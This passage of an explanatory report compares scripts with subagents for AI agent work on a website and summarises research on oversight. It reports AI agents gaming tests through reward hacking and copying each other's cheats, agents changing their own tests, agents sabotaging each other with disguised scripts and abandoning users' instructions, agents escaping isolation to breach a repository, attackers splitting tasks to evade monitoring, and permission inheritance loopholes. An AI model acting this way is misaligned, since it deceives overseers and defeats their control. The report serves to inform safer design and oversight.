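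Similar agents can also fail to use what each one knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual members showed the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

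Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, because discussion reinforced the misleading facts they had in common. Something similar could happen on the website. If seven subagents report a two-year guarantee and the eighth has read that it excludes batteries, the group may settle on two years without exceptions. The experiment didn't include a workflow, but it supports having one agent compare all the promises in a single table.

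Agents also have trouble telling when a report is false. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent used reports from four scripted sources to choose routes, and one source sometimes gave false information. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the unreliable source by where it contradicted the others. As false reports became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models are better at this, but a main agent that receives only one report on each part of the site has no other report to compare it with.

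### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also break a rule on purpose to pass a test, and other agents can copy them. Breaking a rule this way is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study how it spreads.

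Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it recognised the test's input.

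When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding the sentence to single agents' instructions led 30 of 68 to cheat, and 4 of 68 cheated in teams after Vaid removed it.

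Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Opus model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

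Cheats spread even when a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed the test, and no honest solution could pass.

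Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment, with unlabelled code and one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

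Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the code of six neighbours. None of the code carried an acceptance label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

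Cheating could carry over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. A fresh context window can therefore also limit the spread of bad habits.

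These experiments were narrow. Most used one model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. There are also less controlled examples. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a shared library that stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good technique found fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also reports signs of spread, but the strength of the effect is unclear because agents who found the others' messages may already have been trying to cheat.

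Agents can copy each other's tricks only if they see each other's work. They don't see it when a workflow summarises each page in a separate model call, or when subagents report only to a script. Shared notes helped teams solve hard puzzles in Park and colleagues' experiments, but agents that summarise pages or convert dates make few discoveries worth sharing. When agents need a common record, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

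### When a second agent catches the error

One argument for delegation is that a second agent can review the first one's work and catch its mistakes. If the first agent gets a share e of the pages wrong and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, a share e × m of the pages is still wrong after review. For example, if the first agent makes 40 errors on 800 pages and the reviewer misses 20% of them, eight remain. But m has to be the reviewer's miss rate on the errors this agent makes, which may be much higher than its miss rate on errors in general. If both agents misread the same layout, all 40 errors may remain.

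Models are more likely to accept a wrong answer if they produced it themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found this in every model it tested on checking answers to questions about medical images, even after adjusting for some models accepting more answers than others.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

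Still, a reviewer doesn't need to be fully independent to be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why even the same model can catch errors it made earlier. A reviewer can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts that disagree, or look up evidence that the first attempt never used. Review won't help if nobody examines the wrong claim or if the available evidence can't settle it.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the value of a second review using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the originals. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model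 from another company did no better than Opus. Song couldn't verify the raw records of the same-model reviews.

In an earlier pilot that Song describes, later reviewers could read earlier reviewers' conclusions and merely confirmed them. The firm should therefore give a reviewer the original page and the finished summary, but not the first agent's explanation of why the summary is right.

When an agent tests its own script, the test can repeat the agent's mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 28.5% of failed engineering programs, the program and its reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In 12%, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy. One GPT-5.6 Luna test allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that always returned zero would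 have passed.

Having a different model write the test may help. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that in Bhardwaj's experiments, using a different model weakened the link between two agents' failures, but changing only the vendor did not. It proposes testing whether checks written by one model catch more errors in another model's work than in its own.

The safest check uses evidence that the original work didn't depend on. For job (a), the firm's publishing software may store a date for each page, which a script could compare with the converted date. A misread layout wouldn't affect the stored date. The comparison also doesn't rely on an agent noticing that a date looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

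For job (b), a capable reviewer can compare each summary with its page. Job (c) is harder to check, because a reviewer can confirm a reported contradiction by reopening both pages but can't confirm that no others exist. Two separate searches can be used to estimate the total. Suppose one finds 24 contradictions and the other finds 20, with 16 on both lists. The first search found 80% of what the second found, so if the two are independent, the total is about 24/0.8 = 30. Together they found 28, so about two are still missing. If both searches run on the same model, they will probably find the same easy contradictions and miss the same hard ones, and the number still missing could be much higher.

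## What people can inspect, permit and stop

Reviewing finished work can reveal a mistake but can't prevent it. The firm may also want to know what an agent is about to do to its 800 pages, interrupt it partway, and find out afterwards how a page came to change. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, similarly divides the oversight of AI models into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. A script is usually easier to oversee than a subagent at all three stages, but much of that advantage depends on someone reading the code.

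### Before the run

The date script might be 60 lines long. Someone at the firm can read it and see which folder it opens, which formats it recognises and what it does with a date it can't interpret. They can correct a rule while reading the script, or after a trial run on a copy of the site, before any real page changes.

Software can do part of this checking. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have agents write programs that must pass a type check before they run. A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "date", that a programming language attaches to a value, and a type checker tests whether a program's labels fit together. In Haskell, the language they use, types also record a program's effects, such as writing a file or using the network. A program whose type is only "whole number" can calculate a number but can't access a file.

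The ELBA system gives the model the request, a list of functions its program may use and the type the program must have. The model writes a program and ELBA checks it. If the check fails, ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again. ELBA runs only programs that pass.

The paper's main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer supplies functions that search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to a file. The fetching function labels its result "trusted", no other code can apply that label, and the saving function accepts only trusted entries. The agent can still write code to sort or filter the entries. If its code tries to write an invented entry straight to the file with Haskell's ordinary file-writing function, the program fails the type check because the developer hasn't allowed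 that function's type.

The firm could use the same method for job (a), making the date format consistent. It would supply a function that replaces one date on a page and no other way to change a page. Any program that passed the check, however long, would be unable to delete a page or alter a price. The check would still pass a program that read 03/04/2026 as the wrong day, since both readings are valid dates, so the firm would still need to test whether the program changes dates correctly.

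The guarantee covers the whole system only if the code around the agent is written in the same language, and most harnesses are not. Some checks, such as whether a file path leads outside the permitted folder, can be made only when the program runs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack, ELBA completed more tasks than earlier protective systems such as CaMeL.

A person can inspect much less before a subagent runs than before a simple tool does. In Claude Code, a person can open the file that defines a subagent and see its tools, its standing instructions and any limit on its number of turns. But the main agent writes the task message during the run, even when the user has asked for that subagent by name. A person who reads a message such as "resolve the contradictions about guarantees on these 30 pages" still can't tell which pages the subagent will edit or which guarantee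 it will decide is right.

The subagent's tool list is more informative. If it contains only tools for reading and searching, the subagent can't edit a page itself. Zhou and colleagues extend this idea by letting an agent's program call another agent and requiring both agents' programs to pass a type check. A developer can therefore limit a subagent's effects before it starts, although nobody can read its steps until it writes them.

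### During the run

Once the date script is running, its rules don't change, so the main risk is a page unlike any in the tests. A person needs to watch only the count of finished pages and the list of dates the script couldn't read. The script can also stop automatically at set limits, such as 20 unreadable dates.

A subagent makes new choices throughout its work, so someone or something has to check them as they occur. Anthropic gives the example of a hook, a short script that runs before each shell command, for a subagent that should only read a database. The script blocks any command containing a word such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. This is cruder than a type check. It would block a harmless search for the word "update", and it would miss a command that runs database instructions from a saved file, because the forbidden words would be in the file rather than in the command.

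When a subagent working in the background needs permission, Claude Code can also ask a person, by showing the request in the main session with the subagent's name. The person can refuse that one action without stopping the subagent. However, if they grant permission for the rest of the session, perhaps because they are tired of approving one subagent's edits, the grant also covers the main agent and the other subagents.

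People also can't check actions as fast as agents take them. Biricik's subagent edited about 16 pages a minute. A person who spent ten seconds checking each page would need nearly three minutes to check one minute of its work.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once by default, twice his limit, and doesn't limit the total over a session. One of Davenport's main examples is an OpenAI test in which 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face's model repository. Davenport also rejects having agents monitor each other. Google DeepMind researchers favour this approach but admit that nobody yet knows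 how to do it.

His limit of ten is based on judgement rather than measurement. The Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence that people can't follow a swarm because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for those tests. The number of unchecked decisions probably matters more than the number of agents. His proposal would rule out 800 subagents writing summaries at once, but it wouldn't rule out a program that makes 800 single model calls, where each call can only return text and the program decides everything else.

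Watching each subagent separately can also miss what the group is doing. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to different Claude subagents. The same could happen by accident on the website. One subagent might list customers who have complained, another collect their addresses and a third publish the table, and each task would look reasonable on its own. A script that did all three would have the whole sequence in one file, so a reader could see that it publishes the addresses.

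*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report, found that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This strengthens the case for putting work into code wherever possible. Although a test of the date script doesn't reveal why the model wrote it, the result is the same whether or not anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

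### After the run

If a customer complains that a page gives the wrong date, a firm that has kept the script, the old pages and a list of changes can trace the error to a rule and find every other page that the rule changed. The script alone shows what should have happened but not which pages it changed. An agent may delete the script once the job is done, so the firm should have the harness save a copy.

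Subagents leave a longer record than a simple tool does, but it is harder to use. Claude Code stores each subagent's tool calls, their results and its reasoning in a separate transcript file, which it deletes after 30 days by default. A customer might not claim on a wrongly stated guarantee for a year, by which time the transcript could be gone. If 800 subagents had each edited one page, there would also be 800 transcripts to search.

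According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), every logged event that follows from a single instruction carries the same identifier, so a firm that exports the events can reconstruct everything the instruction set off. The firm has to turn on the export before an incident happens.

### How permissions pass to subagents

Soldani distinguishes instructions, which an agent may fail to follow, from controls, which software enforces. For example, a person can tell a subagent to leave prices alone, which is an instruction, or withhold its editing tools, which is a control. He thinks people most often lose control of an agent by confusing the two.

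Some restrictions on a subagent stop applying when the main agent has looser settings. In Claude Code, each subagent can have its own permission mode, which determines when the harness prompts a person for approval. The main agent's mode can override it, as the table shows.

| Main agent's mode | Result if the subagent's own mode is to ask before edits | Result if the subagent's own mode is to accept edits |
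|---|---|---|
| Ask before edits | Asks | Accepts edits |
| Accept edits | Accepts edits | Accepts edits |
| Skip permission prompts | Skips prompts | Skips prompts |
| Plan only | Can't edit | Can't edit |

Suppose the firm defines a subagent that asks before every edit. If an employee then lets the main agent skip permission prompts to save time, the subagent skips them too. This inheritance is riskier because, as Anthropic warns, subagents may have different standing instructions and be less constrained than the main agent. The first row shows the opposite problem, in which a subagent accepts edits although the main agent has to ask. In ELBA, by contrast, an agent can give a subagent stricter limits than its own but never looser ones.

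Tool lists are more dependable, because a subagent doesn't gain an editing tool when the main agent's permission mode changes. But the list has to leave out every tool that can make changes. Anthropic's sample code reviewer is meant to be read-only and has no editing tools, but it can run shell commands, and a shell command can overwrite a file. If the main agent skips permission prompts, the reviewer can probably run such a command without anyone's approval. A rule in the firm's settings that blocks particular commands is safer, since it applies to the main agent and all its subagents.

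An agent that can start other agents can get around the limits on its own tools. For example, a reviewer that can't edit files might start a general subagent that can edit them. Anthropic therefore advises removing the tool that starts agents from any reviewer that should stay read-only. A developer can also restrict a main agent to a list of subagent types it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

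Each layer of subagents also multiplies the work the user has to supervise. If the main agent starts four subagents, each of those starts four, and each of those starts four more, the session has 84 subagents (4 + 16 + 64). In an interactive session, only the summaries from the first four come back to the user. The other 80 report to another subagent, so the user has to open their transcripts to find out what they did.

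Settings may also not work as described. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Use Incorrect Permissions* found in 2026 that subagents started by a workflow could run with looser permissions than Claude Code indicated. The firm can test for such faults by asking a subagent to try a harmless but forbidden edit on a copy of the site. It should repeat the test after updates and in each permission mode its staff use.

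### Stopping everything an agent has started

Telling the main agent to stop doesn't necessarily stop what it has created. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this problem for advanced AI. It defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. One requirement is that the agent create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

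They model an agent that takes an action a, learns whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent values its normal work by a function U_N, while a second function, U_S, rewards shutting down. If it expects more value from one case than from the other, it has a reason to cause or prevent the press. One proposed solution adds a correction f(a) that makes the two cases equal:

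U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a] is the normal value the agent expects from action a if nobody presses the button. With this correction, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but it has no reason to make sure that its creations shut down too.

Suppose such an agent can write the date script in two ways. The plain script has a normal value of 100. The second checks for a stop signal before each page, which makes it slightly slower, so its normal value is 99. If someone presses the button, the plain script keeps running and scores 0 on U_S, while the second stops and scores 50. The corrections are 100 − 0 = 100 for the plain script and 99 − 50 = 49 for the second. Adding these to the U_S scores gives totals of 100 and 99 after a press, the same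 as the normal values. The agent therefore prefers the plain script whether or not it expects anyone to press the button.

Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how little the agent saves by leaving out the stop signal, or how bad it is that its creation keeps running. Their example is software that an agent writes to control heavy machinery, so the requirement covers scripts as well as subagents. They found no formula that met all their requirements. They also point out that an agent shouldn't put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

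Today's language models don't maximise an explicit function like U, so the proof doesn't predict what they will do, but a similar problem arises in practice. The firm asked for consistent dates, and adding a stop signal takes extra work without making the dates more consistent. An agent that has learned to finish tasks quickly may leave the signal out unless someone asks for it.

In Claude Code, a person can easily stop a subagent from a list, and the harness then refuses any message from the main agent that would restart it. If the main agent stopped the subagent, a message from the main agent can restart it. Some subagents can also restart others this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond which found that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is. For example, two agents might each stop on command but restart the other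 whenever it stopped running. The harness's refusal prevents this without relying on either agent's judgement.

Background commands and scheduled jobs are easier to overlook because they can keep running when the list of subagents is empty. A background command can outlast the subagent that started it, and a nightly script doesn't need an agent at all. Claude Code can also schedule agents, and Soldani warns that a scheduled agent runs with every connected credential, sometimes with a classifier approving its actions instead of a person. A nightly script that has only the website's password could do less damage than a scheduled agent that can also use the firm's email.

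The main agent should keep a list of every subagent, background command and scheduled job it starts, and how to stop each one. Long-running scripts should check for a stop signal between pages, and scheduled jobs should have an end date. The main agent might forget, so it would be safer for the harness to keep the list and reject any job without an end date. Someone should also test the stop procedure on a copy of the site.

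The firm also has to decide what "stop" means. Soares and colleagues describe an agent halfway through constructing a building. Switching off its machines at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. If someone stops the date script after 400 pages, it should finish writing the current page and then quit. Restoring the old pages is a new job that should wait for a person's decision.

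### Obstructive scripts and unread code

In an experiment by Anthropic, three copies of the same model each had four hours to convert one shared program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They wrote small scripts that kept shutting down the others' work, and some disguised these scripts as ordinary system software or as another agent's work.

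Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile scripts, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a person to intervene.

A truce was not always good for the users. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking. The agent working in Rust thought about how to choose measures that looked neutral but favoured Rust.

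The hostile scripts were more effective because they had a low degree of agency. Each one kept obstructing the other agents without a new decision from the agent that wrote it, and would have continued after that agent changed its mind if nobody had removed it. A preference for scripts would not have prevented the conflict, but stricter permissions might have, since some agents had administrator rights on the shared machine and could lock the others out. The experiment had no version without scripts, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have caused less trouble by other means.

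Code also doesn't help much if there is too much of it to read. One team proposed 980 changes in Anthropic's 12-hour game-building experiment. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a person about 163 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Even a short script can depend on a lot of unread code if it uses outside libraries. Soldani recommends treating third-party skills and plugins as part of the software supply chain, with the same checks as other software from outside the firm.

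Type checks help because the checker examines every line of a program, however long. A person then needs to review only the functions that the developer allows agents to use, which may be a page of code that rarely changes. Without type checks, the firm can require scripts to be short enough to read and can examine the changes they make on a copy. If nobody will do either, the script's readability is of little use, and a read-only subagent may be safer.

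### When a subagent is easier to control

A script that the main agent runs usually has the same access as the main agent's shell. If that shell can edit the whole site, so can the script, unless the harness runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to everything outside it. A read-only subagent can't edit anything. Claude Code can also give a subagent its own copy of the files, so a person can examine its changes before they reach the originals.

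Narrow access is especially useful when a job involves private data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of starting one subagent per customer, each with access only to that customer's records. A subagent then can't send one customer's data to another by mistake. A script could also process the customers separately, but if it had access to all the records, it would rely on its code to keep them apart.

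A subagent can also read untrusted pages for the main agent. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a customer review, only the subagent sees the original text, but its report could still pass the instructions on. Claude Code therefore marks the report as having no authority from the user, and flags text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions certain permission settings. It doesn't check whether the text is malicious, so the main agent still needs limits on what it can do after reading the report.

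A subagent that is separate enough from the main agent can also review its work. Soldani warns that a carelessly created reviewer may inherit the conversation it is supposed to audit. A fork always inherits that conversation. Subagents also run on the main agent's model by default, but the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors use a different model, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may misbehave together.

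For job (c), finding and resolving contradictions, read-only subagents can compare the conflicting pages and return a table with one row per proposed change, giving the page address, current wording, proposed wording and supporting evidence. A person can approve or reject each row. A short script can then make the approved changes, skipping any page whose wording has changed since the subagent read it.

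## What agent products and their guides do now

An agent can delegate only if its product gives it a way to start a subagent. Some developers fix the order of work in code and don't let the model start subagents. Others allow it but use the harness to limit which kinds of subagents the model can start or how deeply they can nest. Whether an agent follows the least-agency rule therefore depends partly on how developers designed the product.

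### Who decides to start a subagent

Rombaut traced these decisions through the source code of the 13 open-source coding agents in his study. One of them, Agentless, repairs software in ten stages, each a separate script that saves its results to a file for the next. The model answers one prompt at a time and has no tool for starting agents, so the developer has already made these decisions. Rombaut cites a 2025 paper by the developers of Agentless, who found that such a pipeline could match or beat agents on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks. This is one of the few published comparisons between a workflow and agents, but models have since become much better at navigating code on their own.

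Five of the 13 have an explicit way to start subagents. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, has separate tools for starting a subagent, sending it more input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it. It leaves it almost entirely to the model when to use them and what task to assign. The harness sets a maximum depth, and a subagent at that depth doesn't get the tools for starting others.

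In OpenCode, the model also decides when to delegate, but it has to choose from roles such as "explore", "plan" and "general". The harness gives each role its own permissions. An "explore" subagent can search and read files but has no writing tools by default, and a "plan" subagent can't edit most files. Both can still run shell commands, so neither is strictly read-only.

Cline, which runs inside a code editor, has two simpler tools for delegation. It also separates planning from acting, but as modes of one agent. The model switches modes with a tool call, so it can decide that it has planned enough, whereas OpenCode's planner stays restricted for as long as it runs.

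For job (b), the one-sentence summaries, a model in Codex could start subagents and give them any instructions. A model in OpenCode could do the same within the permissions of the role it picked. A pipeline like Agentless would make one model call per page if its developer had programmed it to, and couldn't do anything else.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, shows developers how to wrap a subagent as a tool, so that the main agent can call it much as it would call a search tool or a calculator. The developer decides which subagents exist and whether the main agent has to wait for their results, but the main agent's model decides whether to call them.

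Codex has five tools for handling subagents, each with a name and a description in the model's context window. It has no equivalent tool for writing a script, because the model can do that through the shell. This may tilt the choice towards delegation, since an agent that looks through its tools will find subagents listed but has to think of writing a script itself.

Rombaut cites a survey in which Galster and colleagues examined 2,926 code repositories and found that developers seldom configured skills or subagents. For most users, the maker's defaults and the model's habits determine how much an agent delegates.

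### The guidance for Claude Code

Soldani's handbook, which he checked against the version of Claude Code current on 12 November 2026, gives the clearest written instruction to use code. In a table of needs and suitable means, he assigns a deterministic file or command action to "A script or hook — not a model". He recommends a skill for applying a procedure in the current context, a fresh subagent for independent judgement, several subagents for parallel analysis with clear limits, and a dynamic workflow for jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents.

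Job (a), making the date format consistent, clearly belongs with the script. Job (b), writing one-sentence summaries, fits less well because the table has no entry for a single model call on each item. Someone following the table would probably choose several subagents or a dynamic workflow, although a plain model call can write each summary for about a third of the subagent cost estimated earlier.

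Soldani adds that a hook is less certain than the word "deterministic" suggests. The harness reliably starts the hook at the chosen event, but the hook may fail. If a hook that should block edits to price pages has a mistyped file path, Claude Code normally shows a notice and makes the edit anyway. For most events, the developer can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the action.

When an agent does delegate, Soldani says the task message should state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the answer and what counts as success. It should also tell the subagent when to stop and report that it is unsure. Soldani gives "fix everything" as an example of a task an agent should never delegate.

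Claude Code's defaults make delegation easy. It has built-in subagents that, according to Anthropic, Claude "automatically uses when appropriate". Claude can also start a fork on its own unless the user forbids it. If a user mentions a subagent in an ordinary sentence, Claude still decides whether to start it. To guarantee that it starts, the user has to select it with an @ sign.

In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its current guide for developers who use that model, Anthropic warns that sessions may start more subagents than the task needs. It advises developers to set expectations for subagents.

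The same guide recommends the model's low effort setting for fast subagents that handle large volumes of work. At that setting, Fable 5.2 scored close to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at higher settings. But it is also more likely to stop early and offer to continue later, so a subagent asked to summarise 100 pages might return only 60 summaries. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to finish the whole task, and the main agent can also have a script count the summaries.

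### Folding subagents back into the main agent

Companies often build an agent for each department and then add another to coordinate them. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis argues that many companies should fold these subagents back into the main agent. She describes companies with hundreds of overlapping subagents that nobody owns, and system prompts whose rules conflict because every team has added a sentence. Each team also tests its own part, so nobody maintains a test of the whole.

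The alternative is one agent that starts with short descriptions of its skills and tools and loads the rest on demand. Anthropic gives three reasons for this. First, an agent that has seen the results of earlier steps can connect them better than one that receives only summaries. Second, loading material on demand keeps the context window from filling up, which used to be the main reason for splitting work among agents. Third, models since Opus 4.5 can do far more than most teams expected. Anthropic has cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its more advanced models, partly by moving material into skills and tools that load on demand.

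Anthropic would keep subagents under any of three conditions:

- a single agent's performance gets measurably worse because its context window is too full;
- several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that nobody needs afterwards;
- a single agent struggles to choose the right tool, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Job (c), finding and resolving contradictions, could meet the first two conditions. But the first requires a measurement, so the firm would have to try a single agent before using that condition to justify the subagents.

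Anthropic's evidence comes from comparisons across several unnamed business customers. A single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both a design with subagents and one with a single huge prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. The article gives one figure, from a customer whose single agent ran about twice as fast as its team of agents. Another company found that a dozen specialist subagents made its customer service slow and its tone inconsistent. The article doesn't report the number of tasks or their scores, so readers can't tell how large or reliable the gains in quality were.

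Anthropic also offers a migration kit that guides developers through finding subagents to fold, evaluating alternatives and verifying the result. It includes a demonstration on a mock system. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* that the article also advertises these aids and that no independent evidence supports their benefits.

The recommended procedure starts with testing, for which Anthropic suggests about ten sample tasks with known good results, according to Cornelißen. The team then merges subagents that wait for each other, use the same data or often run together. To get a baseline, it lets the main agent call the remaining subagents as tools. It then merges them into the main agent one by one, turning their prompts into skills and their connections to other systems into tools. After each step, the team checks which tasks' results have changed.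 It runs each task several times, because in one example a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

Ten tasks are enough to catch a common fault, but they can easily miss a rare one. If folding a subagent breaks 5% of requests, ten randomly chosen requests will include none of the broken ones about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In Anthropic's example, a customer support agent became faster after folding but began answering questions about delivery dates itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist. A team whose ten tasks included no questions about delivery dates would have seen the gain in speed but missed this change.

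Folding reduces the number of agents, but it doesn't always reduce how much a model decides. Anthropic would replace subagents and also fixed structures, such as a classifier that sorts requests or a reasoning pipeline with set steps. When those structures are replaced, a model decides steps that a program used to fix. Anthropic reports that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would often cover most of the work. The shipping example shows the risk, since a line of code that looked up the delivery date for every such question would have prevented the mistake.

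### General tools and the cost of a harness

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Graham Neubig made an earlier case for single agents, drawing on his experience building OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. He breaks an agent down into a model, a prompt and a set of possible actions, and asks how to replace several agents with one. Merging their actions is fairly easy, because a few general tools can do most of what specialist agents do. He names writing code, running code and browsing the web, which also let the agent use software that already exists for human developers. Merging the prompts is harder, because the agent needs the right directions for each task without reading those for all the others. Skills that load on demand are one answer to this problem.

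Neubig's argument is about what to try first, and OpenHands can still delegate. In the version Rombaut examined, a main agent could start another, and the harness recorded the delegation in the same history as every other action.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, provide some measurements that support general tools. They ran five models on 100 software and command-line tasks in four harnesses. Claude Code starts with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The barest harness had no instructions and only a shell, which took about 240 tokens to describe. Success rates were similar, and some models did better with the bare harness, where they chained commands or wrote scripts instead of using special tools. Claude Code and Codex could easily cost twice as much as the simple harnesses.

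These tasks were short, however. Their records averaged 19,000 to 62,000 tokens, depending on the model and task set, while two collections of real sessions averaged 99,000 and 140,000. The result is therefore weak evidence about long jobs, where a full context window is most likely to hurt a single agent.

The same researchers found that in the longest sessions, up to 73% of the cost came from rereading text already in the context window, which happens at every call to the model. At their price for Opus 5.5, rereading 100,000 stored tokens costs 2.2 cents. With that much in the window, making 100 searches one at a time would cost $2.20 in rereading, compared with 2.2 cents for a script that made all 100 in one call. Agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned, so a script that prints just the relevant lines also saves money on every later call.

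Separating independent parts of a job also saves money. Park, Yu and colleagues had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on, as in the graphs behind the bridge-edge results. They estimated what each run would have cost if each part had included only the material it needed. The estimated saving was 2% for the shortest runs and 30% for the longest. Because the estimate is based on finished runs, it assumes that the labels were right and that the agent would have worked equally well with less to read.

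A subagent is one way to get that saving. Park, Yu and colleagues instead built Agency, a software layer that sits on top of an existing harness and removes unneeded material from the context window. They said they did this because other methods often rely on users' decisions or unpredictable model behaviour. Together, their techniques cut costs by up to 35% with little loss of accuracy. The harness provides the separate contexts, and no model has to decide whether to delegate.

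### A script that calls a model when it needs one

Will Larson came to prefer code after a model failed at a small job. *Building an internal agent*, his series of posts about an agent he built at the company Imprint, describes a chat channel where engineers posted code changes for review. People often forgot to mark changes as merged, so others wasted time opening them.

He wrote a prompt that told a model to find which of the last ten messages had exactly one link to a code change. The model looked up each change and added a "merged" mark if the change was merged or closed. This usually worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and reviewers then ignored those changes. The errors defeated the purpose, because a mark is useful only if people can trust it without checking.

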